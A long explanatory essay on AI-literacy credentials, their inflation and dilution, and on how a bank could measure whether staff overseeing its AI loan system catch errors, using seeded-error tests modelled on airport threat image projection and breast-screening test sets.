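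Signalling works here only because the credential costs other workers more. If it cost everyone y, both groups would compare 2 − y with 1, so either everyone would obtain it or nobody would. A two-hour course for €100 comes close to this case, because careless and careful reviewers pay the same fee and spend the same two hours.

Making the exam harder won't help if its difficulty isn't related to skill at oversight. Spence points out that how hard a credential is to earn can be related to one ability but not to another. An advanced AI exam that mainly tests technical vocabulary is easiest for people who learn new terms quickly. Jonas could be one of them and still overturn too many correct decisions.

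AI may also make credentials easier for everyone to earn. In *AI-Generated Work Is Breaking the Links Between Degrees and Real Skills*, Downes (2026) discusses a paper by Meng, Zhang and Li, who argue that students can now use AI to earn qualifications without the competence those qualifications are supposed to certify. An AI-literacy test taken at home has the same weakness. If a chatbot can answer the questions, candidates who understand the material have little advantage over those who don't.

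Spence also assumed that employers eventually learn how productive their workers are and revise their beliefs. That assumption is doubtful in AI oversight. If the bank never learns which errors Marta and Jonas missed, it could keep paying extra for a certificate that has nothing to do with catching errors.

### Six million AI badges in a year

*Pearson Credly passes 150 million digital credentials* (Salivio, 2026) reports that AI-related credentials on Credly, a platform that other organisations use to issue digital badges, grew by 125% in one year and 506% in two. There were more than six million of these badges in the latest 12 months. If those growth rates refer to badges issued per year, there were about 2.7 million in the previous year and one million in the year before that. One person can earn several badges, so the number of holders is smaller.

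The number of different credentials is also large. Credential Engine (2025), an American non-profit, found that more than 134,000 providers in the United States offered 1,850,034 credentials, including 1,022,028 badges. Its 2022 count was lower, but it has since changed its method and included more badge programmes, according to Colleges4us' *Over 1 Million Digital Badges on Offer in the U.S* (2025). The difference therefore isn't a reliable measure of growth.

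OpenAI wants to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. It originally planned certifications for different levels of AI fluency, from basic use at work to prompt engineering. It then launched a course, AI Foundations, through pilots with employers including Walmart, Accenture and BCG (OpenAI, 2025). People who complete the course earn a certification, and can work towards a "full OpenAI Certification" by taking more courses and completing a practical project. OpenAI's Chaya Nayak told Congress that the full credential shows that someone can apply AI effectively and responsibly at work, not just that they have been exposed to it.

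OpenAI also runs a free Academy, and more than four million people had engaged with its content by September, according to *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026). Most courses take 30 to 110 minutes. Learners who score at least 80% on a test of 10 to 20 questions get a badge, but OpenAI says these badges are not certifications. People earn the actual credentials through an app that is open only to invited organisations with business or education accounts.

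The Academy also has a course called AI Foundations, so two applicants could both list AI Foundations on their CVs when one has a certification and the other has a badge that OpenAI says is not a certification. Employers already have this difficulty with Six Sigma belts.

### Employers ask for more

Suppose 100 people apply for ten reviewing jobs at the bank. If 20 of them have the basic AI certificate, the bank can save time by interviewing only those 20. If 90 have it, requiring it removes only ten people, so the bank asks for the advanced certificate instead. Because of this credential inflation, Marta now has to take another course to stay on the shortlist, even though the work is the same.

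In the classic accounts, the sociologists Ronald Dore (*The Diploma Disease*, 1976) and Randall Collins (*The Credential Society*, 1979) argued that employers had raised their schooling requirements by more than the work itself had changed.

The basic certificate may remain a requirement even after everyone has it. In another version of Spence's model, employers pay 1 to anyone without the credential and workers' average productivity, 1.5, to anyone with it. If the credential's length is 0.4, able workers keep 1.3 after the cost of obtaining it and other workers keep 1.1. Both groups obtain it, since either amount is more than the 1 they would get without it. Spence called the result "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". The employer can't use the credential to tell the groups apart, but an applicant without it would still be paid only 1.

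Credential inflation is hard to demonstrate. *The Role of Nondegree Credentials in Education and Training* (Strohl, 2026) found that about three-quarters of American workers aged roughly 25 to 54 with a certification or licence also have a college degree. Perhaps a degree is no longer enough for many jobs, which would suggest inflation. But some workers may have earned the certification first and gone to college later, and the data don't show the order.

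*The market value of non-degree credentials* (Levy Yeyati, Seyal and Henn, 2025) analysed the CVs of 37.7 million American workers. A worker's first job-relevant credential was associated with 3.8% higher pay, and a first irrelevant one with 1.8%. Each further relevant credential was associated with another 1.0%, and further irrelevant ones with no increase.

Certifications, which often involve rigorous checks, kept raising pay as people collected more of them, but only if they were relevant to the job. With badges and short-course certificates, only the first raised pay, whether or not it was relevant. Levy Yeyati and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with signalling, because employers learn nothing new about someone from a second badge. If so, badges stand to lose the most value as they become common, and much of the recent growth in AI credentials is in badges.

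The workers chose which credentials to list, and those with more credentials may already have been more ambitious. The averages also don't show whether the gain from a particular badge shrinks as more people earn it. Advertisements for the same reviewing job over several years would be better evidence. Researchers would still have to check that the job had stayed the same, because an employer whose staff have started using AI may have a good reason to ask for AI training.

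Many credentials seem to do little for pay. *Holding Credentials Accountable To Outcomes* (Sigelman, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) found that only 12% of credentials brought significant wage gains, though the best tenth brought nearly $5,000 a year. *Measuring What Matters* (Andreason, Rao and colleagues, 2026) argued that wage gains alone were too narrow a test. When it also counted moves into a new field and later career progress, about one credential in three was effective, but 69% still offered minimal value. Both studies come from the Burning Glass Institute. Experts have cautioned states against relying on the institute's data, according to the education news site Work Shift. As with Six Sigma belts, higher pay isn't evidence of better work.

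### The standard falls

Dilution happens when people can earn a credential with less ability than before. Suppose the bank has 100 reviewers, half of them competent, and all of them take an exam. The table compares a strict exam with a lenient one. 80% of the competent reviewers pass either exam, but 20% of the others pass the strict one and 60% pass the lenient one.

| | Strict exam | Lenient exam |
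|---|---|---|
| Competent reviewers who pass | 40 | 40 |
| Other reviewers who pass | 10 | 30 |
| Certificates issued | 50 | 70 |
| Share of holders who are competent | 80% | 57% |
| Share of people without a certificate who are competent | 20% | 33% |

The percentages for holders are the number of competent people who pass divided by everyone who passes, 40/50 and 40/70. With the lenient exam, the bank can report 20 more certified staff, but the number of competent staff stays the same. Since half the bank's reviewers are competent, Marta's certificate then raises the chance that she is competent only from 50% to about 57%.

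The share of certificate holders who are competent can also fall without any change to the exam. If the certificate becomes popular, it may attract less prepared candidates, so that only a quarter of those who take the strict exam are competent. Of every 100 candidates, 20 competent people and 15 others would then pass, and the share would again be 57%.

Retakes also matter, because someone with a 20% chance of passing each independent attempt has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of passing at least once in four. Nearly all the competent reviewers would also pass within four attempts, so 63% of holders would be competent.

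OpenAI lets Academy learners retake a failed test with a new random selection from a bank of 50 questions. With 20 questions per test, a learner would have seen about 78% of the bank after three attempts. Retakes like these help people learn the material, but they make the badge less useful for telling learners apart.

Some Six Sigma belts are even easier to obtain. Six Sigma Online's *Six Sigma Black Belt Training & Certification in Warehousing* costs $995 and includes the lower belts. Candidates take 33 short multiple-choice exams, earning the White Belt after the third, the Yellow Belt after the eleventh and the Green Belt after the twenty-fourth. They need 70% on each exam, but they can look up the answers, have no time limit and can retake an exam as often as they like. The course doesn't require a project.

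This company's graduates and people who completed two verified projects for ASQ can both call themselves certified Black Belts, so an employer who sees only the title learns less from it. Selling four belts together doesn't in itself dilute the credential, because each belt still requires more exams than the last. The company may also never have had a stricter standard.

A company can also use an older credential's reputation to promote a new one. In *Companies invent credentials without proof they pay off*, Butrymowicz (2026) investigated IronCircle, an American company that ran cybersecurity courses under universities' names and closed in June 2026. It had promised students a voucher worth about $400 for the CompTIA Security+ exam, which many employers recognise. When one student asked for his voucher, an adviser recommended IronCircle's own new credential instead and said it aligned with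 the CompTIA one. A CompTIA spokesman said the course was probably not enough to pass the Security+ exam. CompTIA has an interest in saying so, and the spokesman hadn't heard of the new credential, but few of the students Butrymowicz interviewed had taken and passed the exam, and many said they didn't feel ready.

### The knowledge goes out of date

A certificate can also lose its value when the exam was strict, because holders can fall behind as the AI systems they oversee change. Suppose 80% of holders are competent when they pass, and a quarter of those still competent fall behind each year. After one year 60% of holders are competent, and after two years 45%, a smaller share than with the lenient exam.

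Six Sigma Online advertises that its certificates never expire. It compares them to college degrees and suggests that other providers require renewals mainly to increase their income. That suggestion has some merit, and a lifelong Six Sigma certificate may do little harm because the underlying statistics change slowly. A lifelong certificate in overseeing AI would be harder to defend because AI changes much faster.

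Credential Engine cites a prediction that 39% of a worker's existing skills will change significantly by 2030. Some skills will change more than others.

Strohl argues that short credentials can respond to changes in the labour market more quickly than degrees because they don't have to go through the same university procedures. OpenAI, for example, updates its Academy courses as its products change. That helps new learners, but someone who earned a badge last year would have to take the course again to benefit.

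### Would another tier help?

When too many people hold the basic certificate, the obvious remedy is to add a higher one, and Spence's model offers some support for this. If credentials came only in lengths of 1 and 3, able workers could not distinguish themselves, because other workers would lose nothing by also obtaining the shorter one and the longer one would not be worth obtaining. Adding a credential of length 1.5 would let able workers distinguish themselves.

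Whether an advanced exam helps depends on what it tests. After the lenient exam, 70 reviewers hold the basic certificate and 40 of them are competent. Suppose they all take an advanced exam that tests something the basic exam missed, and that again passes 80% of competent people but only 20% of the others. Then 32 competent reviewers and six others pass, so 84% of advanced holders are competent. If the advanced exam merely repeats the basic one in more difficult language, all 70 may pass, which would leave the share at 57%.

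Even the good advanced exam is an inefficient remedy. It leaves 18 of the bank's 50 competent reviewers without an advanced certificate, and everyone has to prepare for two exams. Making the basic exam strict again would bring the share to 80% with one exam and leave out only ten competent reviewers. Before paying for a higher tier, the bank should check whether it can improve the lower one.

Certifiers have a financial reason to prefer the new tier. Six Sigma Online also sells Level II and Level III Black Belts for $200 each. Each requires one project, which can be "real or hypothetical". A candidate may write a sensible plan for an invented project, but an employer can't tell whether it would have worked.

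*OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges* (Haranas, 2026) shows how quickly people can earn new credentials. It describes OpenAI's programme for companies that sell and install its products, which opened in July 2026 with three company tiers: Select, Advanced and Elite. In November, Colleen Kapase, who runs the programme, said its requirements were probably the highest she had ever seen and that partners were "just blowing through them". Staff at these companies were about to pass OpenAI's 2026 target of 300,000 badges. That month OpenAI added 18 "competencies".

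The rapid progress may mean that the partners are very capable, and the tiers also depend on sales, so partners can't reach them through exams alone. The competencies may be useful to a customer who needs help with a particular product. But if most partners reach Elite, customers will need another way to choose between them. A badge target also gives an issuer a reason not to fail many people. OpenAI's goal of certifying 10 million Americans creates the same incentive, whether or not the company acts on it.

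ISACA, a professional body for people who audit and secure computer systems, offers separate advanced AI credentials in audit, security management and risk. A fourth, in AI governance, is being trialled and will launch in early 2027, according to *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026). An employer that needs an AI auditor can probably learn more from an audit credential than from a higher level of general AI literacy. But the governance credential could start another round of credential-seeking, because ISACA describes it as an umbrella over the other fields. People with a specialist credential may feel they need it too, even if their jobs don't change.

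### When everyone has the basics

A course can be worthwhile even if its certificate no longer distinguishes anyone. Nearly every applicant to the bank can read, so the bank would learn almost nothing from a reading certificate, but people still benefit from being taught to read.

Spence wrote that education can be productive, and that if it is productive enough for its cost, everyone will invest in it and it may stop working as a signal. For example, if a short AI course makes every worker worth 0.5 more, and costs able workers 0.1 and others 0.2, everyone should take it. The employer still won't know which workers are able, but they will all do better work.

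There is plenty of room for such a gain. In a 2025 ISACA poll of more than 3,000 people who work in fields such as security, audit and risk, 32% said their organisation gave no AI training to any employee. Some credentials now take very little time to earn. Teachers, for example, can earn NCCE's *AI Ready. Educator Led* credential online in under an hour. The midwife study suggests that basic instruction can help a great deal where people start with none, though an hour won't make anyone an expert. Wide training might also make Marta's job easier, because a manager who has learned how a loan system can fail may be less likely to ask her for 400 decisions a shift.

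This defence works only if people learn something useful from the course. Reading about ChatGPT's weaknesses, for instance, didn't protect students from its wrong answers. The defence is also a better argument for training than for certificates, because the bank could teach all its staff without certifying any of them. A certificate may still motivate some people to finish the course, and they can show it to their next employer. But once everyone at the bank has one, the bank needs another way to choose its reviewers.

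## What would show that certified staff oversee AI well?

The bank could choose its reviewers by testing how well they find deliberately planted errors without flagging correct decisions. Airports and breast-screening programmes already test staff in similar ways, and people who do well on these tests tend to find more real threats and cancers. The same test could show whether certification makes reviewers better, but only in a study that compares the scores of otherwise similar people with and without a certificate.

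### Building a seeded-error test

The bank should begin with mistakes its loan system has made, which it can find in complaints and corrected decisions. It can recreate them in copies of closed files, with the names changed. One file might give an income of €420 instead of €4,200, and another might leave out an applicant's second job. The test should include omissions because they can be especially hard to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. People may have different blind spots, but a test with only wrong numbers couldn't show whether they miss omissions too.

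Someone who didn't plant the errors should confirm that each planted decision is wrong and that a reviewer could tell from the file. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, replaced 34 of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos with wrong ones and showed them to 12 experts. The researchers left eight of the 34 out of the analysis because they weren't valid errors. In some cases, experts didn't agree on the right rating. With these eight included, the 12 experts could have lost marks for missing errors that weren't there.

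The seeded files then go into the ordinary queue at a low rate, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from experiments in which people searched images for a target, such as a weapon or a tumour. When targets were rare, people were about as good at telling them from harmless objects as when targets were common, but much more reluctant to report one. The effects were largest in the smaller experiments, so the average may be too high. Still, an exam in which half the decisions are wrong would probably overstate Marta's catch rate in her daily work.

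For each file, the software should record whether the reviewer objected, why, and what she did next. The reason matters because someone who objects to nearly everything will catch most errors by accident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models as overseers, reports a 99% catch rate alongside a 58% false-flag rate. It therefore also counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer rejects a wrong output and correctly identifies the error.

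Reviewers should see their results, but probably not after every file. When errors are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that nothing was wrong, which may teach people to stop expecting errors. Caruso's team found that in experiments with feedback after each image, people became more reluctant to report rare targets. The bank could instead send Marta a weekly list of the errors she missed and the correct decisions she flagged. Only one of the publications tested feedback on whole blocks of images, so a weekly list might not avoid the problem.

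The share of test files that contain errors can also change how people work. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 users of a medical image-labelling app looked for cancerous blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and users learned at once whether they had labelled those correctly. A fifth of the other images showed a cancerous cell. When the researchers increased the share of known images that showed a cancerous cell from a fifth to a half, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. A bank that seeds many errors may therefore make its reviewers more suspicious, and they may catch a smaller share of errors once the test ends.

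No seeded error should reach a customer. At airports that insert fictional weapons into X-ray images, the screener learns from the system that the weapon wasn't real, then inspects the bag again without it. The bank's seeded files are closed, so nobody is waiting for an answer, but the software must also be unable to send a letter or change an account if Marta approves a seeded file. Somebody outside her team should keep a list of these files and check every evening that they have all left the queue. If the bank can't guarantee these safeguards, it should run the test on a separate copy of the system. The Spanish regulator's guide suggests forcing errors only on such a copy. Staff should know that tests take place, as airport screeners do, but not which files are tests.

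### Thirty-two errors out of forty

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each check a batch of 1,000 decisions, made up of 40 seeded errors and 960 decisions that experts have confirmed as correct.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught, out of 40 | 32 | 36 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 90% |
| Correct decisions flagged, out of 960 | 48 | 288 |
| False-flag rate | 5% | 30% |
| d′ | 2.5 | 1.8 |

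B catches four more errors than A but also flags 240 more correct decisions, or 60 for each extra error it catches. If a colleague needs four minutes to recheck a flagged decision, rechecking B's false flags takes about 19 hours and rechecking A's takes about three.

The statistic d′ measures how well each reviewer tells wrong decisions from right ones, regardless of how readily they object. For A it is 0.84 − (−1.64), or 2.5, and for B it is 1.28 − (−0.52), or 1.8. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, A would catch about 39 of the 40 errors if A objected as readily as B. The bank could get this result by telling A to flag more readily. Telling B to flag less would lower B's catch rate to well below A's.

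With only 40 errors, though, luck strongly affects the results. The 95% interval for A's catch rate runs from roughly 65% to 90%, and B's from 77% to 96%, so the bank can't be confident that B really catches more. The gap in d′ is uncertain too, because two equally good reviewers would differ this much by chance about six times in a hundred. The only clear difference is in false flags, which the test measures on 960 decisions.

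A larger test would narrow the interval. If A caught 80 out of 100 seeded errors, it would run from about 71% to 87%. Adding correct cases can also make the estimate of d′ more precise if the test has few of them. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, consider a reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct cases. With 100 errors and 100 correct cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. Raising the number of correct cases to 400 reduces it to 0.16.

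In a live queue, nobody has confirmed that the other 960 decisions are correct. If the system is wrong once in 100 decisions, about ten of those 960 are real errors, and a reviewer who flags one should get credit for it. An experienced loan officer should therefore recheck everything reviewers flag and a random sample of what they approve.

When errors are this rare, even a good reviewer's flags will mostly be mistaken. Of 1,000 ordinary decisions with ten errors, reviewer A would catch eight and wrongly flag about 50, so roughly six in seven flags would be false. A flag should therefore lead to a second look rather than automatically reverse the decision.

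### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. In the European Union, screeners who find too few of these fake weapons must get more training.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to distinguish a screener's skill from luck. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. On average, a screener had to see 125 fictional weapons in six months for a reliability of 0.7, and 214 for 0.8. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory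 retraining.

A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data well, gives the reliability of a longer or shorter test:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is the new length divided by the old one. If a 100-image test has a reliability of 0.7, a 40-image test has a reliability of 0.4 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), or 0.48. More than half the variation in scores on a 40-error test would be luck. If Marta reviews 300 decisions a shift and 4% of them are seeded errors, she would see 12 a shift and reach 214 in 18 shifts. Loan reviewers may differ from each other more or less than screeners do, so the bank would have to calculate its own figure.

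The scores also predicted how well screeners found real weapons. Buser's team used the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with prohibited items in their bags. When a screener's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the item were nearly 50% higher. Earlier research they cite found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this is the strongest evidence for the method so far. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the fictional ones. Someone at the bank who catches 90% of seeded errors may likewise catch a smaller share of real ones.

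The test became less informative over the four years because nearly everyone began to score highly. Screeners may have improved or come to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images once the average catch rate approaches 90%.

A more basic weakness of the airport's scores was that they left out false alarms, so a screener who sent every bag for a hand search would have had a perfect score. The system couldn't distinguish a needless alarm from a justified one about, say, an oversized bottle of shampoo.

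Frequent tests might also help people catch more rare targets, but with more false alarms. Researchers have tried several ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked in one set of experiments, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two people checking every image with one person checking each image and using the time saved to check extra images that always contained a target. In an experiment with simulated tumours, people given the extra images found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and d′, a measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets, stayed about the same.

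Chen and Howe's participants were young adults, not radiologists. The paper also cites two experiments in which bursts of frequent targets did improve d′, one with baggage screeners and one with staff who examine cervical cells. Seeded errors are therefore better established as a way to measure oversight than as a way to improve it.

### Sixty mammograms, twice a year

Everyone who reads breast-screening images in the UK must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which offers them a set of 60 cases twice a year. The sets contain difficult cancers as well as healthy and benign cases, so they can measure both missed cancers and false alarms.

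Chen and James (2020), in *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test*, compared readers' test scores with their everyday work. Readers with unusually poor scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, while the others found 7.9, a difference of three or four cancers a year for someone who reads 5,000 women's images annually. A bank could use a similar test to decide whose work to examine more closely.

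It is less clear that taking the tests improves readers' performance. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 Australian readers before and after their first test set. The median number of cancers they found rose from 55 to 62 per 10,000 cases, but the increase could be due to chance, and the study had no comparison group.

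Readers who later found more cancers had caught more of them in the test but correctly cleared fewer healthy cases (a median of 66.5%, compared with 83% for the other readers). An overall measure of how well readers told cancers from healthy cases didn't predict who would improve. Some of those who improved may simply have been quicker to call women back, like reviewer B. They had also started with lower detection rates, so part of their improvement could be a recovery from two unlucky years.

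Test sets can also target false alarms. In 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set to help readers recognise features that don't need further investigation. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, compared 317 readers' results in the ordinary rounds before and after that set and found significantly fewer recalls afterwards. These readers had volunteered, and fewer recalls are an improvement only if readers still find the cancers. The bank could similarly give reviewer B a batch of correct decisions that look suspicious.

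### Pilots and reactor operators

Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to stage during ordinary work. Operators of American nuclear reactors practise specified emergencies every year, on a simulator where necessary, and take an annual operating test. They must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Those who work fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

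Some evidence supports requiring recent practice. Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted manual landing performance better than total flying experience did. The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that practice made the difference. Gan and Gan also found no study that isolates how practice affects people's later ability to detect errors. Still, the pilot study is a reason to let Marta's certificate lapse if she stops reviewing files, even if her job title stays the same.

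The bank would also have to record how much she reviews. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because using automation doesn't maintain that skill. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

### Testing the certificate

To separate what the course teaches from the ability people bring to it, the bank could randomly choose half of its uncertified reviewers to take the course now and have the other half take it next year. A few months after the first course, it would test both groups on the same seeded errors. To test a higher tier, it would run the same experiment with people who already hold the basic certificate.

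The comparison must include everyone assigned to the course, even those who drop out. Otherwise the bank would be comparing reviewers persistent enough to finish with a group that includes less persistent ones. The bank could also randomly choose, within both groups, who may reverse decisions without a manager's signature. Comparing the four resulting groups would show the separate effects of the course and the extra authority.

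Managers may not want to train only half a team, and colleagues may share what they learn. The bank could therefore train whole teams in random order, with three of its 12 teams starting each quarter. Researchers would compare trained teams with teams still waiting. Gan and Gan propose this design, called a stepped wedge, to study how an automated checking tool affects people's own skills. Every team eventually gets the course, which makes the study easier to accept but leaves no untrained teams for a long-term comparison. The analysis also has to allow for changes over time. If the supplier releases a new model in July, when half the teams have had the course, scores before and after July will differ for reasons unrelated to training.

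If the certification scheme already exists, researchers can compare people who narrowly passed the exam with people who narrowly failed. The two groups should be almost equally able, so a sudden jump in performance at the pass mark would suggest that the certificate made a difference. Because both groups took the same course, the jump would show the effect of holding the certificate, for example through confidence or extra authority, and not the effect of the course.

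This comparison needs many candidates close to the pass mark, and researchers can learn little from it about people who scored far from the mark. Retakes also weaken it, because most of those who just failed may have the certificate a month later. Researchers should therefore group people by their first score, whether or not they later passed a retake. They should also check for a suspiciously large number of candidates exactly on the mark, since examiners may have helped some of them pass.

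### How many reviewers a trial needs

Suppose the bank wants to know whether an advanced course raises the catch rate from 60% to 70%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a gain if it is real, and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of independent observations it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive and 0.84 the chance of detecting the gain. This gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 350.

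Thirty-five people who each judge ten seeded errors would not be enough, because one person's results resemble each other. A careful reviewer tends to catch most errors and a careless one few. If results within a person correlate at 0.2, the bank must multiply the total by

1 + (m − 1) × 0.2

where m is the number of errors each person judges. For ten errors the factor is 2.8, so each group needs about 990 judgements from about 100 people. Giving each person 40 errors instead of ten would reduce this only to about 80 people. More errors per person measure each reviewer better, but they don't replace more reviewers.

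If only half the people assigned to the course finish it, and the others gain nothing, the average gain falls to five points, and the trial needs about four times as many people to detect it. Few banks have that many reviewers, but a certifier with customers at many banks could run one. The trial should count false flags as well as errors caught.

### What a good score can hide

People behave differently when they notice a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some fictional weapons look artificial, which could undermine the method. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the images at one airport to be unrealistic. At the bank, an old date format might reveal that a file was seeded. After a test, the bank could ask reviewers to guess which files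 were seeded. If they do better than chance, the seeded files need to be made more realistic.

Screeners may also relax once they learn from the system that a bag contains no fictional weapon, even though it could contain a real one. This is one reason airports still need covert tests with real objects. The bank's equivalent would be to have an experienced officer recheck a sample of Marta's ordinary decisions.

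Rare, severe failures are harder to imitate. A seeded-error test measures only how well people find the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant. Some failures also show up only across many files. If the system starts refusing everyone from one postcode, each refusal may look reasonable on its own. The bank would have to simulate several weeks of decisions to see whether anyone notices the pattern and gets the system stopped.

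Scores also go out of date when the system changes. Before an update, the bank could run the old and new versions on the same closed files and have experts examine the decisions that differ. The new version's mistakes would become the next seeded errors. This comparison would miss mistakes that both versions make, so the experts should also check some of the decisions that match. Rerunning the same files every week would help reveal changes the supplier hadn't announced.

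A short test is enough to find reviewers who miss most errors of a new kind after an update. Suppose the bank plants 20 such errors and requires reviewers to catch at least 12. About 99% of reviewers who typically catch 80% of these errors would pass, but fewer than 1% of those who typically catch 30% would. The test couldn't reliably distinguish someone who catches 70% from someone who catches 80%.

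Some AI work, such as a very large computer program, is now too long or too difficult for its overseer to check unaided, so the overseer may use other AI systems to look for faults. In Litvak's experiment, the AI systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, while the best one alone caught 71. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and a person using all of these systems might have to sort through many.

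An overseer who depends on such help should take the test both with and without it. A high score with the tool may reflect the tool more than the person, and may hide a decline in the person's own skill. After hospitals introduced AI into colonoscopy, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. Gan and Gan describe this study, which was observational and can't rule out other causes, such as a change in patients.

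Gan and Gan also simulated organisations that choose how much practice to pay for. The one with the best automated checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when the checker first failed, because its staff no longer practised. Although these figures are simulated, they show why a score earned with a tool is a poor guide to how well staff will catch errors when the tool is down.

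Even when an output is hard to check, the bank can test staff by planting a known error in work that experts have already verified. But no test can show that people will find faults that nobody knows how to recognise. In that case, a higher certificate cannot replace restricting the system to work people can verify, or delaying a decision until an independent check is possible.

### What each tier should have to show

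A certificate for overseers should name the system, the version and the tools the holder used in the test. Its tiers should match the work overseers do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which deals with individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for problems across many outputs and gets the system changed. The table applies this distinction to the bank. Its numbers are starting points, since no study has tested them for AI overseers.

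| Tier | What the holder must demonstrate | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| User: works with AI outputs | Recognises the system's most common errors in a short practical test and passes doubtful cases to the right person | After a year, or when the employer changes the system |
| Reviewer: checks individual decisions | Reaches the required catch rate and false-flag rate on at least 100 seeded errors at normal working speed, and stops the system in a drill | After a year, after three months without reviewing, or when an update changes the errors |
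| System lead: monitors the system as a whole | Finds a fault hidden in several weeks of simulated decisions, works out which customers it affected, and decides whether to suspend the system | After a year without a new exercise, or when the bank replaces or substantially changes the system |

A system lead who reviews files should also hold the reviewer certificate, because someone can be good at reading trends and still miss an incorrect income figure. Jonas could then move up without anyone assuming he is better than Marta at her job.

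The bank should set the required rates according to how serious each kind of mistake is, and test reviewers with their usual workload and authority. A reviewer who falls just short should get another batch, because a score based on 100 seeded errors has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. New reviewers could start with a shorter test and work under supervision until they have seen 100 seeded errors.

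When an update makes Marta's certificate lapse, she could keep working by reviewing files alongside a colleague who has already passed the test for the new version, until she passes it herself. Reactor operators who miss their required shifts similarly return under supervision.
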